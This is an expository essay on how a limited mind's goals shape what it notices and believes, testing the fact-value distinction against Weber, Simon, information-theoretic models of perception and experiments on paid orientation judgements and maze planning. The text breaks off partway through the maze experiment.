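# How goals shape what a limited mind notices and believes, and whether facts stay separate from values

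## The question, and the two answers to it

The fact-value distinction is the thesis that claims about how things are differ in kind from claims about what is good or ought to be, and that neither kind settles the other. Philosophers have mostly treated it as a thesis about claims. But claims come from minds, and every actual mind is limited. It cannot notice, store or think through everything around it, so it has to select, and its goals guide the selection. The question is how far that influence reaches. One answer is that goals decide only which facts a mind pursues. The other is that they also help determine what it takes to be true.

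Suppose two people view the same top-floor flat on the same afternoon. One is a cellist who practises at night. She knocks on the party wall, hears the neighbour's radio through it and notices the bare floorboards. The other has a two-year-old, and he notices that the stairs have no gate and the balcony rail is low. Hardly anything would appear on both their lists, but they don't yet disagree about any facts, since each could accept everything the other noticed.

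Both of them also see a brown stain on the bedroom ceiling. The cellist, who badly wants the flat, thinks it came from an old leak that was repaired long ago. The father is lukewarm about the flat and thinks the roof still leaks. Here they do disagree about a fact, and their wishes may have something to do with it. Perhaps one of them has made a mistake that a more careful person would have avoided. Or perhaps every limited mind lets its wishes influence its beliefs all the time, and the stain only makes this visible.

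### Hume and Weber

The usual starting point is a remark by the Scottish philosopher David Hume in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He observed that writers on morality begin with statements using "is" and "is not", then switch without warning to statements that all contain "ought". Since "ought" expresses a new relation, Hume asked for an explanation of how it could be deduced from statements of an entirely different sort, which he said seems inconceivable. Later philosophers have generally read him as denying that it can be done.

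Just before this remark, Hume argues that if you examine a wilful murder from every side, you will find passions, motives, volitions and thoughts, but no further fact that is its vice. You find the vice, he says, only when you look into yourself and notice a sentiment of disapproval. He takes that sentiment to be a matter of fact, but about the person judging rather than the act.

Much of this can be true whatever one thinks about limited minds. "The roof leaks" does not imply that nobody should buy the flat, and "it would be dreadful if the roof leaked" does not imply anything about the roof's condition. These are points about logic, and both can hold even if a buyer's dread of a leak affects what she believes. The logical gap between claims of fact and claims of value does not show that a mind forms either kind independently of the other.

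The German sociologist Max Weber, in *Objectivity of Social Science and Social Policy* (1904), connected the distinction between facts and values to the problem of selection. He argued that reality is inexhaustible. Even a single act of exchange has more components than anyone could describe and more causes than anyone could trace, and nothing in the things themselves shows which ones deserve attention. A finite mind can study only a finite portion of reality, and its values determine which portion it chooses.

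Weber distinguished choosing a topic because it matters, which his readers call value relevance, from passing a value judgement. In his example, prostitution is as much a cultural phenomenon as religion or money. Scholars study all three because they touch on things people care about, and studying them does not imply praising them. Values determine what an investigator studies and how deeply, but not whether the findings are correct. Weber imagined a Chinese reader with no feeling for European ethics, who could reject the ideals under discussion but would still have to accept a correct proof. The encyclopedia entry *Social Science, Value Free* divides the position into two claims, that the truth of a hypothesis in no way depends on anyone's preferences and that no set of facts requires anyone to have a particular preference.

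Weber admitted that scholars' personal values had influenced their arguments even about simple causal connections, depending on whether a result helped or hurt their ideals. He attributed this to human frailty and did not exempt himself or his fellow editors. He also granted that an investigator's point of view matters a great deal in building the scheme of concepts for an inquiry, but insisted that everyone must follow the same norms of thought when using it. This second concession is harder to reconcile with separating facts from values, because a scheme of concepts limits which findings anyone can state.

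Hammersley (2017) reports that social scientists now widely reject Weber's ideal of value neutrality, and argues that they do so mostly because they misunderstand it.

### Belief and desire as separate numbers

Measuring both goals and beliefs makes it easier to ask whether goals change beliefs. A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Bayes' rule is a formula for revising a credence when evidence comes in. It follows from the definition of conditional probability: the probability of A given B is the probability of both A and B, divided by the probability of B.

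Take the stain. Say that of every 100 flats like this one, 20 have a leaking roof, so that a buyer who knows this starts with a credence of 0.2 in a leak. She touches the stain and it is damp. Of the 20 leaking flats, 18 would have a damp stain. Of the 80 sound ones, 8 would have one too, from condensation. That makes 26 flats with damp stains, and 18 of them leak, so her credence should rise from 0.2 to 18/26, or about 0.69. In symbols:

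P(leak | damp) = P(damp | leak) × P(leak) / P(damp) = (0.9 × 0.2) / 0.26 ≈ 0.69

How much she wants the flat appears nowhere in the calculation.

Utility is a number that measures how much an agent wants an outcome. The standard procedure in Collins's *Subjective expected utility theory* is to assign each final outcome a utility and a subjective probability, multiply the two, and add up the results. Suppose walking away is worth 0 to both buyers, and a flat with a sound roof is worth 10. A leaking roof would ruin the cellist, so that outcome is worth −20 to her. The father has a brother who mends roofs for free, so it is worth −2 to him. Both have a credence of 18/26 that the roof leaks. Buying then has an expected utility of (8 × 10 − 18 × 20)/26, about −10.8, for her and (8 × 10 − 18 × 2)/26, about 1.7, for him. She should walk away and he should buy, even though they agree on how likely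 the roof is to leak.

In the example, she should buy only if her credence in a leak is below 1/3, and he should buy only if his is below 5/6. If both have a credence of 1/2, it makes sense for her to treat the roof as leaking and for him to treat it as sound. Someone who heard only her "it's not fine" and his "it's fine" would think they disagreed about a fact. They do if "belief" means the plain yes or no, but not if it means the credence.

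Expected utility theory keeps belief and desire separate. In *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015), Ortega, Braun and colleagues write the theory with one function for the probability of each observation given an action and another for the desirability of each pair of action and observation. The agent combines the two functions only by multiplying them. Ortega and colleagues list the idea that probabilities and utilities are "orthogonal concepts" among the widespread beliefs that show the theory's influence. The economist Robin Hanson makes the same distinction in plain language in his essay *Beware Value Talk*. He says that values are about us and what we want, that beliefs about facts are about everything else, and that most of the work in an ordinary decision is finding out the relevant facts.

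An observer can infer unique probabilities and utilities from an agent's choices only by assuming that the utility of an outcome does not depend on the state of the world. Without that assumption, the observer could raise the probability of a state, shrink the utilities within that state to match, and still predict exactly the same choices.

### Why a limited agent has to select

So far, the agent has had no limits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes the perfectly rational agent of economic theory as having complete information about the options, perfect foresight of their consequences and the means to solve whatever optimization problem results. Bounded rationality is reasoning and choosing well without these advantages, with limited time, memory, attention and computing power.

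The idea comes from the American social scientist Herbert A. Simon. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he found a complete lack of evidence that people perform the classical calculations in choices of any complexity. He proposed to treat limits on computing as constraints on the problem, just as an animal's top speed limits what it can do. His model therefore has two sets of options, all those open to the agent and the smaller set it considers. It also has the possible outcomes, a value for each, and a mapping from options to outcomes, which is the agent's knowledge of what each option leads to.

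At first the mapping may be so coarse that, as far as the agent knows, any option could lead to any outcome. Refining it takes effort. Simon's agent first picks some satisfactory outcomes. It then gathers information only about the part of the mapping that involves them, and stops once it finds an option whose possible results are all among those outcomes. Simon tried this kind of procedure on two middle-game chess positions. Eight further moves by each player allow about 10^24 legal variations, but he could reduce the lines of play to examine to fewer than 100 in each position.

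The saving depends on settling for "good enough". Ortega and colleagues explain that an agent has to compare an option with every other option to establish that it is the best, but only has to look at that option to establish that it is satisfactory. In Simon's example, a house seller regards $15,000 as acceptable and takes the first offer above it. The standard rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find.

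The order of these steps matters for the question of facts and values. The agent consults its goals before it refines its knowledge, and refines it only where those goals require it. Two agents who start from the same coarse picture but have different goals will end up with pictures that are detailed in different places. Simon noticed something similar when he gave students and friends a problem in which one option promised either a very large profit or ruin. They disliked that option and were so reluctant to stay within the choices he had set that they tried to invent new ones. He also observed that an agent's simplifications produce discrepancies between its model and reality, and that these discrepancies help explain its behaviour.

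In 1956 Simon turned to the agent's surroundings. Miłkowski (2016) stresses in *Models of Environment* that the structure of the environment was among the most important factors in Simon's account of bounded rationality. An agent can get by with a simple mechanism of choice if its environment is structured so that such mechanisms work. Ignoring most things may then do it very little harm.

### Where goals could enter

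Between the world and a finished belief there are several points at which a goal could make a difference. In the case of the flat they would be these:

1. The question asked. The cellist wonders about noise, the father about falls.
2. The evidence gathered. She knocks on walls and he tests railings.
3. The distinctions a sense draws. An ear that could tell only loud from quiet would give her no way to tell a radio from a conversation.
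4. What the agent notices. The radio was playing for both of them.
5. What the agent remembers. A week later he has the height of the rail and has lost the colour of the floor.
6. The hypotheses considered. Neither of them may think of a burst pipe in the loft.
7. How much evidence is enough. She has more to lose from a leak, so she may want a surveyor's report where he would not.
8. The credence itself. With the same damp stain in front of them and the same figures, one says 0.69 and the other 0.3.

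Nobody in this debate denies that goals act at the first point, and hardly anybody denies that they act at the second. A goal would most plainly count as corrupting a belief at the eighth. The points in between are harder to place, because an effect there can be described as a choice of topic or as a change in what the agent believes. If the cellist never thinks of a burst pipe, she divides all her credence among the causes she did think of. We could say that she neglected a question, or that she formed a false belief about the roof.

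### The separation view and the entanglement view

According to the separation view, values determine which questions are asked and how much effort they get, but not what is true or how strongly given evidence supports it. Its defenders can accept that an agent with other aims would have other evidence, other memories and even other concepts. They can also accept that the stakes affect how much evidence one should demand before acting, since utilities belong in decisions. But they hold that the relation between a body of evidence and a hypothesis stays the same whatever the agent's goals. If a wish changes a credence, they count the change as an error, however common, that the agent could in principle find and correct. Weber takes this view in his remark about human frailty.

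According to the entanglement view, a limited agent's goals and factual beliefs cannot be fully separated, because its goals help form those beliefs. The agent has only a simplified picture of the world, with no complete picture against which it could check the simplified one and subtract the influence of its goals. Any checking also uses the same scarce time and attention, which its goals again allocate. The view does not require anyone to accept that wishing makes something true, that one person's facts are as good as another's, or that an "ought" follows from an "is".

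"Cannot" could mean two things here. On a modest reading, no limited agent ever finishes separating facts from values, though each particular influence can be corrected once somebody points it out. A defender of separation could agree with nearly all of that. On a stronger reading, even the correct response to the evidence depends on what the limited agent wants. The two views directly conflict only on the stronger reading.

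Should two agents with different goals, given the same evidence and the same knowledge of how it was selected, reach the same credences? This question is the equal-evidence test. It includes knowledge of selection because the way evidence was selected affects what it supports. Suppose the cellist hands the father ten photographs of the flat's walls, and every one shows a crack. If she pointed the camera at random, the walls are probably in a terrible state, but if she photographed only cracks, he has learned just that there are some cracks. He can allow for how her aims affected her choice of pictures only if he knows about it.

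The word "should" also matters, because it limits the test to good reasoning. If an experiment found that people with different goals give different credences on the same evidence, a defender of separation could reply that some of them reason badly. The two agents must share their starting credences as well, since otherwise their conclusions could differ for reasons unrelated to their goals.

A defender of the separation view answers yes. A defender of entanglement can answer no, and say that for an agent who must economise, the right credence depends partly on what the credence is for. Or they can accept the yes but deny that it matters, arguing that two limited agents with different goals never have the same evidence. The light from the flat reached both buyers' eyes in much the same way, so they shared the evidence if evidence means the light. But if it means what each buyer took in, their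 aims had shaped it before they began to reason.

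## An animal whose senses carry too little information

If the cellist's evidence is only what she took in at the viewing, her goals had already shaped it before she began to reason. It is hard to tell from a real flat how much this matters, because nobody can list everything there was to take in, but a mathematical model makes such a list possible. *Bounded Rationality, Abstraction, and Hierarchical Decision-Making* (Genewein, Leibfried and colleagues, 2015) works out what an imaginary animal ought to perceive if it can take in only a limited amount of information. The best senses for the animal depend on what it wants, but it reasons from what they deliver exactly as an impartial observer would.

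### Four mushrooms and one bit

A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Suppose a wood contains four kinds of mushroom in equal numbers: edible red, edible brown, poisonous red and poisonous brown. Identifying a mushroom's kind takes two bits, one for edibility and one for colour. Now suppose a forager's senses can carry only one bit.

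She gains 1 from eating an edible mushroom, loses 3 from eating a poisonous one and gets 0 for leaving it alone. With the edibility bit, she eats the edible half and leaves the rest, so she earns 0.5 per mushroom on average. With the colour bit, red and brown mushrooms are each still as likely to be poisonous as edible. Eating would earn her (1 − 3)/2 = −1 on average, so she leaves every mushroom and earns 0. A painter who collects red mushrooms for pigment needs only the colour bit, because edibility doesn't matter to him.

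The forager and the painter examine the same edible red mushroom, each with the sensor that suits them. The forager is certain that it is edible and has a credence of 1/2 that it is red, while the painter is certain that it is red and has a credence of 1/2 that it is edible. Their credences differ but, unlike the two buyers' opinions about the stain, don't conflict. Neither has ruled out the truth, and if they talk to each other, both will end up certain that the mushroom is edible and red.

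The general measure comes from the American mathematician Claude Shannon. He measured uncertainty about the state of the world, W, by its entropy, H(W) = −Σ p(w) log₂ p(w), which is 2 bits for four equally likely mushrooms. A percept, X, is whatever the senses deliver. Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing the percept reduces uncertainty about the world, on average:

I(W; X) = H(W) − H(W | X)

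With either one-bit sensor, one bit of uncertainty remains, so the mutual information is 2 − 1 = 1 bit. A channel is anything that turns inputs into outputs with fixed probabilities, such as an eye or a telephone line. Its capacity is the largest mutual information possible when we can choose how often each input occurs.

These definitions don't depend on what the information is about, so one sensor can carry more information than another and be worth less. Shtraukh-Adamsky, Adamsky and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Less Information Pay?*, examined all 15 ways of sorting four equally likely states into categories. One of them, applied to the mushrooms, groups the red ones together but tells the two brown ones apart. Half the time it identifies the mushroom exactly, which gives 2 bits, and half the time it leaves two possibilities, which gives 1 bit, for an average of 1.5 bits. Yet a forager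 using it would judge edibility correctly only 75% of the time, while the one-bit edibility sensor would allow no mistakes. With the payoffs above, the forager would earn 0.25 instead of 0.5.

She loses because the sensor draws the wrong distinctions, not because it carries too much information. As Shtraukh-Adamsky and colleagues point out, splitting a sensor's categories without merging any cannot lower the best score it allows, provided the extra detail brings no penalty. Their preprint has not been peer-reviewed, but its cases are small enough to check by hand.

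### Nine sizes of animal

The imaginary animal meets other animals of nine sizes. Sizes 2, 3 and 4 are insects, sizes 6, 7 and 8 are rodents, and sizes 10, 11 and 12 are cats that would eat it. It can ambush, sneak up or flee, and it also has special hunting patterns for particular sizes. Insects hear badly, so sneaking up on them works better than waiting in ambush, while ambush works better on rodents. Peng, Genewein and colleagues (2018) recomputed the example in *An information-theoretic on-line update principle for perception-action coupling* and set out the payoffs that matter: each size of insect has its own best hunting pattern, one general method works as well as any other on all the rodents, and only fleeing is any use against cats.

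The animal has two stages. A perceiving stage turns the size w into a percept x with probability p(x|w), and an acting stage turns the percept into an action a with probability p(a|x). The acting stage has no access to the size except through the percept. The animal should choose both sets of probabilities to maximise

E[U(w, a)] − (1/β₁) I(W; X) − (1/β₂) I(X; A)

The first term is expected utility, averaged over all encounters. The other terms subtract a penalty for the information used in each stage, which is 1/β₁ units of utility per bit in the first stage and 1/β₂ in the second. I(W; X) measures how much the percepts reveal about size. I(X; A) measures how much the actions depend on the percepts, and is zero for an animal that behaves the same way whatever it perceives.

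Economists had already used a similar idea. Genewein and colleagues list among their precursors Christopher Sims's theory of rational inattention (2003), which treats a person's attention as a channel with limited capacity. Their own model applies separate penalties to perceiving and acting, so a limit in one stage can change what is worth doing in the other.

The best percepts follow this rule:

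p*(x|w) = p(x) exp(β₁ ΔF(w, x)) / Z(w)

Here p(x) is how often the animal has percept x overall, and Z(w) is a scaling factor that makes the probabilities for each size add up to 1. ΔF(w, x) measures how well the animal does if it meets size w and acts on percept x. It is the expected utility of those actions, minus a charge for departing from the animal's usual mix of actions:

ΔF(w, x) = Σₐ p*(a|x) U(w, a) − (1/β₂) D(p*(a|x) ‖ p(a))

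D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. In words, the better the animal fares by acting on a percept when it meets a given size, the more often that size should produce that percept. When information takes little effort to process, β₁ is large and even small advantages matter. As β₁ approaches zero, the mix of percepts becomes the same for every size.

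If two sizes have the same utility for every possible action, ΔF is the same for both whatever the percept, so the rule gives them the same percepts. Their physical similarity has no effect. For example, sizes 4 and 6 are two units apart, and so are sizes 10 and 12. An animal with plenty of capacity should tell 4 from 6, because one is an insect and the other a rodent, but it has no reason to tell 10 from 12.

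The equations are circular, because the best percepts depend on what the animal does with them and the best actions depend on what the percepts indicate. Genewein and colleagues start from arbitrary values and recalculate each equation from the others until nothing changes. They have no proof that this procedure always finds the best solution, though when the penalty on information is small in both stages, no behaviour could bring a greater reward than the one it finds. Peng and colleagues used a small neural network as the perceiving stage and adjusted it slightly after each simulated encounter. After about 50,000 adjustments, the network reached the same value of the objective as Genewein's procedure. The two papers share several authors, so the match checks the calculation but is not independent confirmation.

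For comparison, Genewein and colleagues gave a second animal a plain size sensor, whose output is the true size plus random noise. They started with a light penalty on information in both stages and set the noise so that both animals' percepts carried about 2 bits. If all nine sizes are equally common, telling them all apart would take log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits, so neither animal can do it reliably. The first animal's optimal percepts mostly distinguish five classes, one for each of the three insects, one for the rodents and one for the cats, which would take about 2.1 bits. The plain sensor uses part of its 2 bits to tell one cat from another, and the animal that relies on it earns less.

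Then they made each stage more expensive in turn:

| Price of information | What the best percepts separate | Comparison with the plain size sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Low in both stages | Each insect size, rodents, cats | Same information, higher expected utility |
| Ten times higher in the acting stage | Prey from predators | Same expected utility, less information |
| Eight times higher in the perceiving stage | Prey from predators | Same information, higher expected utility |

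When the animal can use only a little information to choose its actions, it can't treat insects and rodents differently. Since it responds to both in the same way, it has no use for percepts that tell them apart, even though perceiving is no harder than before. When its senses can carry only a few bits, those bits go to the distinction that keeps it alive. Genewein and colleagues remark that an animal with either limit would not "understand" the concept of a medium-sized animal. Goals can therefore affect which categories an animal has, as well as which it emphasizes, so two animals that live among the same creatures can lack each other's categories.

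*Analyzing Abstraction and Hierarchical Decision-Making in Absolute Identification by Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2019) describes a test of the same theory on eleven people, including the lead author. They watched half-second clips in which some of the moving dots traced an ellipse, then pressed a button to say how round it was. A correct answer earned 1 point on one of twelve narrow buttons, 0.8 on one of six broader ones and 0.6 on one of the three broadest. Choosing correctly takes about 3.6 bits of information among twelve buttons, 2.6 among six and 1.6 among three. Someone limited to 2.6 bits would score more by pressing the correct broader button for a certain 0.8 than by guessing between two narrow ones for an average of 0.5.

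The experimenters made the ellipse harder to see and cut the time for answering from 5 seconds to 450 milliseconds. The participants adjusted the breadth of their answers to these limits, as the theory predicts. A simple recognition program could identify every ellipse even in the hardest clips, so the clips contained enough information and the viewers were failing to pick it up. The button presses record which answers people gave, not how the ellipses looked to them. A person who presses a broad button says less about the ellipse, but what they say can still be true.

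### What the animal believes

So far, utility has influenced what the animal perceives. It also influences what the animal does, through the rule for the acting stage:

p*(a|x) = p(a) exp(β₂ Σ_w p(w|x) U(w, a)) / Z(x)

The animal favours actions with high expected utility, and it weights the possible sizes by p(w|x), its credence in each size after the percept. That credence comes from Bayes' rule, just as the credence in a leaking roof did:

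p(w|x) = p(w) p*(x|w) / p(x)

This is the ordinary Bayesian posterior, the credence that results from combining the prior credence with the evidence. Utility helped to determine p*(x|w), which is how the sensor responds to each size, but given that sensor, the animal updates its beliefs as a disinterested statistician would. It doesn't raise its credence in insects because it would like to eat one, or in cats because a cat would be dangerous. If the three cats are equally common and the percept indicates only "cat", the animal has a credence of 1/3 in each, which is right given what it knows.

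Genewein and colleagues solved only for the best trade-off between utility and information costs, and Bayesian inference was part of the solution rather than an assumption. The animal's payoff depends on which sizes it actually meets, so weighting them in any other way would lower it. This supports the separation view, because even an agent that cares only about its own payoff does best here with impartial credences. An animal with quite different tastes would arrive at the same credences if it received the same percept and a full description of the sensor that produced it, so in this model the answer to the equal-evidence test is yes.

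Some of this arises because the model penalizes only the information that passes from the world to the percept and from the percept to the action. Working out the posterior carries no penalty, and neither does storing how common each size is or how the animal's senses respond to each one. A real animal would have to learn and remember these facts and do the calculation.

The same framework can also describe how a limited mind updates its beliefs. Genewein and colleagues show that one can treat hypotheses as actions and score each by the logarithm of the probability it gives the evidence. When β = 1, the best response is to follow Bayes' rule exactly. At a lower β, the evidence counts for less. The cellist's damp stain should raise her credence in a leak from 0.2 to 0.69, but at β = 1/2 it raises it only to 0.43. How much she wants the flat still doesn't appear in the calculation. But if thinking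 harder raises β, her wishes could affect how hard she thinks, and so how close she gets to 0.69.

### An alarm whose errors are not worth remembering

An alarm shows what can happen when an animal has to pay to know its own senses. Say that a predator is present 10% of the time. The alarm fails to sound for 1% of predators, and it sounds on 30% of the occasions when there is none. Out of 1,000 occasions, a predator is present on 100, and the alarm sounds on 99 of them. On the other 900 it sounds 270 times. That makes 369 alarms, of which 99 are real:

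P(predator | alarm) = 99/369 ≈ 0.27

This may still be an excellent alarm. If fleeing does the animal 1 unit of harm and failing to flee from a predator does 100, then over the 1,000 occasions the animal flees 369 times and fails to flee from a predator once, for a total of 469 units. An alarm that misses 5% of predators and goes off on 5% of the other occasions would make only 50 mistakes instead of 271. But five of those mistakes would be missed predators, which do 500 units of harm, and the animal would flee 140 times, for a total of 640. The first alarm is therefore better for an animal that wants to stay alive, even though it is wrong more than five times as often.

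None of this requires a false belief. An animal that knows the error rates will hear the alarm, have a credence of 0.27 in a predator, and flee, because a 27% chance of losing 100 is much worse than losing 1. Now suppose the animal lacks the capacity to keep track of the error rates, so it takes the alarm at face value and is practically certain that a predator is there. It flees on the same 369 occasions and does just as well, but on 270 of them it believes in a predator that doesn't exist.

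Unlike the forager, who did not know the mushroom's colour but believed nothing false about it, this animal is wrong, and its interests determine the direction of its error. Given those interests, an alarm that errs on the side of caution was better for the animal, and a record of the alarm's errors was not worth the memory.

Whether the alarm is a belief about predators or just makes the animal run depends on what else the same inner state does. Suppose the animal also has to decide whether to give up its nest, a loss of 50, when staying near a real predator would mean a loss of 100. It should leave only if its credence in a predator is above 1/2. An animal that knows the alarm's error rates stays, with an expected loss of about 27. One that assumes the alarm is right leaves and loses 50. If the alarm affects decisions about the nest, the hunt and the choice of path in this way, it functions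 as a belief, though a poor one.

Defenders of the separation view can answer that two animals that hear the same alarm and know the same error rates should both have a credence of 0.27, whatever their goals. The gullible animal isn't a counterexample, because it doesn't know how its evidence came about, and the equal-evidence test requires that knowledge. Its belief is mistaken, and it could correct the mistake by counting.

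The animal could count, but counting takes memory, and in the example it had better uses for its memory. A defender of entanglement will say that every limited animal is in this position with respect to most of its senses. It can perhaps check one alarm, but it can't keep error rates for all of them, let alone for its methods of estimating those rates. Which ones it checks will again depend on what it wants. This supports the modest reading of entanglement, on which no limited agent ever finishes correcting its errors. The stronger reading would require that 0.27 is not the right credence for such an animal. The example gives no reason to think that, since even explaining what is wrong with the animal's belief requires using 0.27.

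### Paying people to see diagonals

Experiments are needed to show whether human senses adjust to payoffs in a similar way. Neuroscientists have often assumed that the early senses simply pass on as much information as they can, which they call infomax coding. According to *Design principles for cost functions in optimal sensory coding*, neurons have a limited range of responses and should devote most of it to stimuli that are common or that matter for behaviour. An experiment has to separate the effect of how common a stimulus is from the effect of how much it matters.

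Schaffner, Bao and colleagues (2023), in *Sensory perception relies on fitness-maximizing codes*, tested 86 people in Zurich. On each trial, participants saw two striped patches for 0.6 seconds and had to choose the one whose stripes were closer to 45 degrees. In the accuracy condition, every correct choice was worth 15 Swiss francs and a wrong one nothing. In the reward condition, participants got the value of whichever patch they chose, from 1 franc for horizontal or vertical stripes up to 46 francs for a perfect diagonal, so a wrong choice between two nearly equal patches cost very little.

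Stripes close to horizontal or vertical appeared most often in both conditions, as they do in natural scenes. The experimenters adjusted the difficulty for each person, so that people chose correctly about 77% of the time in both conditions. The median payoff was 15.00 francs in the accuracy condition and 14.70 in the reward condition. Because the conditions were so similar in these ways, any difference in how people saw the patches would have to come from what the mistakes cost.

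The prediction takes a little arithmetic. Let f be how common an angle is, and σ the amount of noise in a person's sense of angles near it. People confuse two patches only if the difference between them is not much bigger than the noise, so the number of mistakes grows in proportion to f²σ, with f squared because both patches have to come from the same neighbourhood. In the reward condition each mistake also costs the difference between the two patches, which is itself roughly σ. The loss therefore grows as f²σ². Now suppose that the visual system has a fixed total of 1/σ to share out among the angles. It makes the fewest mistakes if 1/σ is proportional to f, and it loses the least money if 1/σ is proportional to f^(2/3). Precision is 1/σ², so:

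- for accuracy, precision ∝ f²
- for reward, precision ∝ f^(4/3)

The supplement to *Sensory perception relies on fitness-maximizing codes* derives the best precision for each angle. In the experiment, horizontal and vertical stripes were about 3.4 times as common as exact diagonals, so the best precision for them is about 11 times that for diagonals in the accuracy condition, but only about 5 times in the reward condition. People in the reward condition should therefore become better at judging diagonals and somewhat worse at judging the common angles.

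The results roughly matched this prediction. During training, people's choices between the more diagonal patches improved more in the reward condition than in the accuracy condition (estimate 1.46, standard error 0.65). The article gives a probability below 0.001 that the effect runs the other way, but a table in the supplement gives 0.012, which fits the estimate and its standard error much better. Schaffner and colleagues also fitted the exponent of f, for which the theory predicts 2 and 4/3. By the end of training it was 0.38 lower in the reward condition (standard error 0.14), a bit more than half the predicted difference of 0.67. Overall sensitivity in the reward condition did not change, which counts against the idea that people simply got better with practice.

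These choices might reflect a change in how people decide rather than in how they see. To test this, participants did another task before and after training, in which they saw one patch and turned another until its stripes matched. This task gave them no reason to favor diagonals. After reward training, their settings became less variable for diagonal stripes and more variable for stripes near horizontal or vertical, compared with the change after accuracy training. In a second experiment, each person trained with patches in only two of four positions on the screen, and the shift after reward training appeared only in those two. Early visual areas keep a map of the visual field, so this suggests a change early in vision.

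The matching task provides weaker evidence than the choices do. For each of the three main comparisons, the one-sided probability of an effect in the opposite direction was about 4%, and an ordinary two-sided test would give roughly 8%. The predictions were specific and the results all point the same way, but none of the results would be strong evidence alone.

The brain imaging adds less than the article's abstract suggests, because nobody was scanned during the orientation task. Schaffner and colleagues instead reanalysed scans from an earlier study. *How usefulness shapes neural representations during goal-directed behavior* (Castegnetti, Zurita and De Martino, 2021) had asked 30 people to imagine that they had crashed on a desert island, and to picture using each of 120 items either to light a fire or to anchor a boat. A wooden chair is useful for a fire but useless as an anchor, while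 a safe is the reverse. The experimenters looked for brain regions in which items of similar usefulness for the current goal produced similar patterns of activity.

They found such regions in the prefrontal cortex, and concluded that these regions, "unlike sensory cortices", reorganise items by usefulness. But Schaffner and colleagues, using the same maps, found usefulness patterns in early visual areas too, mainly V2 and V3. Some of these patterns might reflect material rather than usefulness, because whether something burns depends largely on what it is made of, which people can often see. Schaffner and colleagues acknowledge that the scans don't directly support their quantitative theory, and that these areas may still register ordinary visual features.

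They also trained neural networks on the task, with a narrow layer that limited how much information could pass from the images to the decision. Networks trained for reward kept more information about diagonals, and less about angles near horizontal and vertical, than networks trained for accuracy. Then they took a network trained for accuracy, froze its early layers and retrained only the later ones for reward. It kept losing reward no matter how large they made the later layers. When they let the early layers change too, its loss of reward fell to that of a network trained for reward from the start. Later stages can't recover information that an early stage has discarded, which explains why payoffs would have to affect an early stage of vision. The networks don't add any evidence that human vision works this way.

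Attention is one way senses could retune quickly. *Efficient coding theory of dynamic attentional modulation* (Młynarski and Tkačik, 2022) simulates a visual system that keeps adjusting the thresholds of 512 model neurons so that they respond only to features the current task requires. This removed much of the neural activity without making the system less accurate. As in the predator-prey model, the system finally uses Bayes' rule to turn neural responses into beliefs.

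A sense can serve a goal without magnifying whatever is valuable. Schaffner and colleagues consider a quantity like salt, where a middling amount is best. They calculate that precision should dip around the ideal amount, because mistakes there do very little harm. If a sense registered only how good the food was, the animal couldn't tell whether to look for more salt or less. They therefore propose that the senses encode the amount of salt and a later stage compares it with the ideal. The results of simulations of evolving perception also depend partly on payoffs that peak at a middling amount.

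No direct replication or detailed critique of the orientation experiment seems to have appeared by October 2026. The theory has received more attention. *Bayesian efficient coding* contains further cases in which the best neural code depends on how harmful different errors are, as well as on how much information gets through. *A comparative study of sensory encoding models for human navigation* (2025) still treats whether accuracy is the main aim of sensory systems as an open question.

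If the finding holds up, payoffs change how precisely people perceive each angle. The model that fits the data has the same prior credences and the same Bayes' rule in both conditions, and only the noise at each angle differs. That noise also affects people's average answers. Estimates of angle tend to lean away from the common orientations and towards the diagonal, and the model predicts that moving precision to the diagonals will shrink this bias. Two people looking at the same patch could therefore give slightly different answers on average because they had been paid differently. But if wanting something changed how it looked, the bias should have grown in people who earned more for diagonals, because they would have begun to see patches as more diagonal. Their bias decreased after training, and so did that of people who earned a flat 15 francs.

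The participants also had an advantage over the animal with the alarm. After every choice, the experimenters showed them both patches again for three seconds, with the true angles. They could learn, without giving anything up, how their own eyes went wrong, so the experiment can't show what people come to believe when that knowledge takes too many resources to keep.

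## What people notice when they plan a route through a maze

The stripes in the orientation experiment were near the limit of what people could tell apart, but people also ignore things they can see clearly. In *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021) gave people mazes in which every wall was in plain view. The walls people remembered best afterwards were mostly those that affected which route to take. Ho and colleagues had predicted which walls these would be, using a theory of what a planner with limited resources should think about.

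### Which walls are worth thinking about

A construal is a model of a task that includes only some of its causes and effects. Ho and colleagues give the example of someone who plans to pull a coffee table across the living room without taking the couch into account, and then backs into it.

In a maze, each obstacle adds one cause and effect: if you try to move into it, you stay where you are. A construal is a choice of which obstacles to include. The planner works out the best route through the simplified maze and then follows it in the real one. The value of a construal c is

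VOR(c) = U(π_c) − |c|

Here π_c is the best plan for someone who considers only the obstacles in c, and |c| is the number of those obstacles. U(π_c) is that plan's score in the real maze, where each step subtracts 1.

A maze has two obstacles, and the best route through it takes 10 steps. Obstacle A blocks an alley that looks like a shortcut, and a planner who ignores the obstacle wastes 6 steps. Obstacle B is in a corner that no sensible route goes near.

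| Obstacles considered | Steps taken | Charge for considering them | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 0 | −16 |
| A only | 10 | 1 | −11 |
| B only | 16 | 1 | −17 |
| A and B | 10 | 2 | −12 |

The planner should keep A and drop B. If the goal were in the corner behind B, the reverse might be better, even though the maze would be the same.

The formula doesn't reward wishful thinking, because it scores each plan in the real maze. A planner who wants the alley to be open gains nothing by leaving out A. But leaving out a wall that matters can be worthwhile. If considering an obstacle subtracted 7 from the score instead of 1, the best construal would be the empty one, which would score −16, against −17 for A alone. The planner would take 6 extra steps but avoid the 7-point penalty for considering A.

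Ho and colleagues assumed that people usually choose the best construal but sometimes a slightly worse one. This let them predict how likely a person is to include each obstacle.

### Testing the theory

In the first experiment, 161 people each steered a dot through 12 mazes, each with seven blue obstacles. After every maze, the experimenters highlighted the obstacles one at a time and asked people how aware they had been of each at any point. Ho and colleagues rescaled the eight-point ratings to 0–1. When the theory's probability for an obstacle was one standard deviation higher, rated awareness was 0.133 higher on average (standard error 0.003). Ho and colleagues also sorted the 84 obstacles into high and low, once by the theory and once by people's average ratings. The two sortings agreed with an effect size of w = 0.52, which is large by the usual convention.

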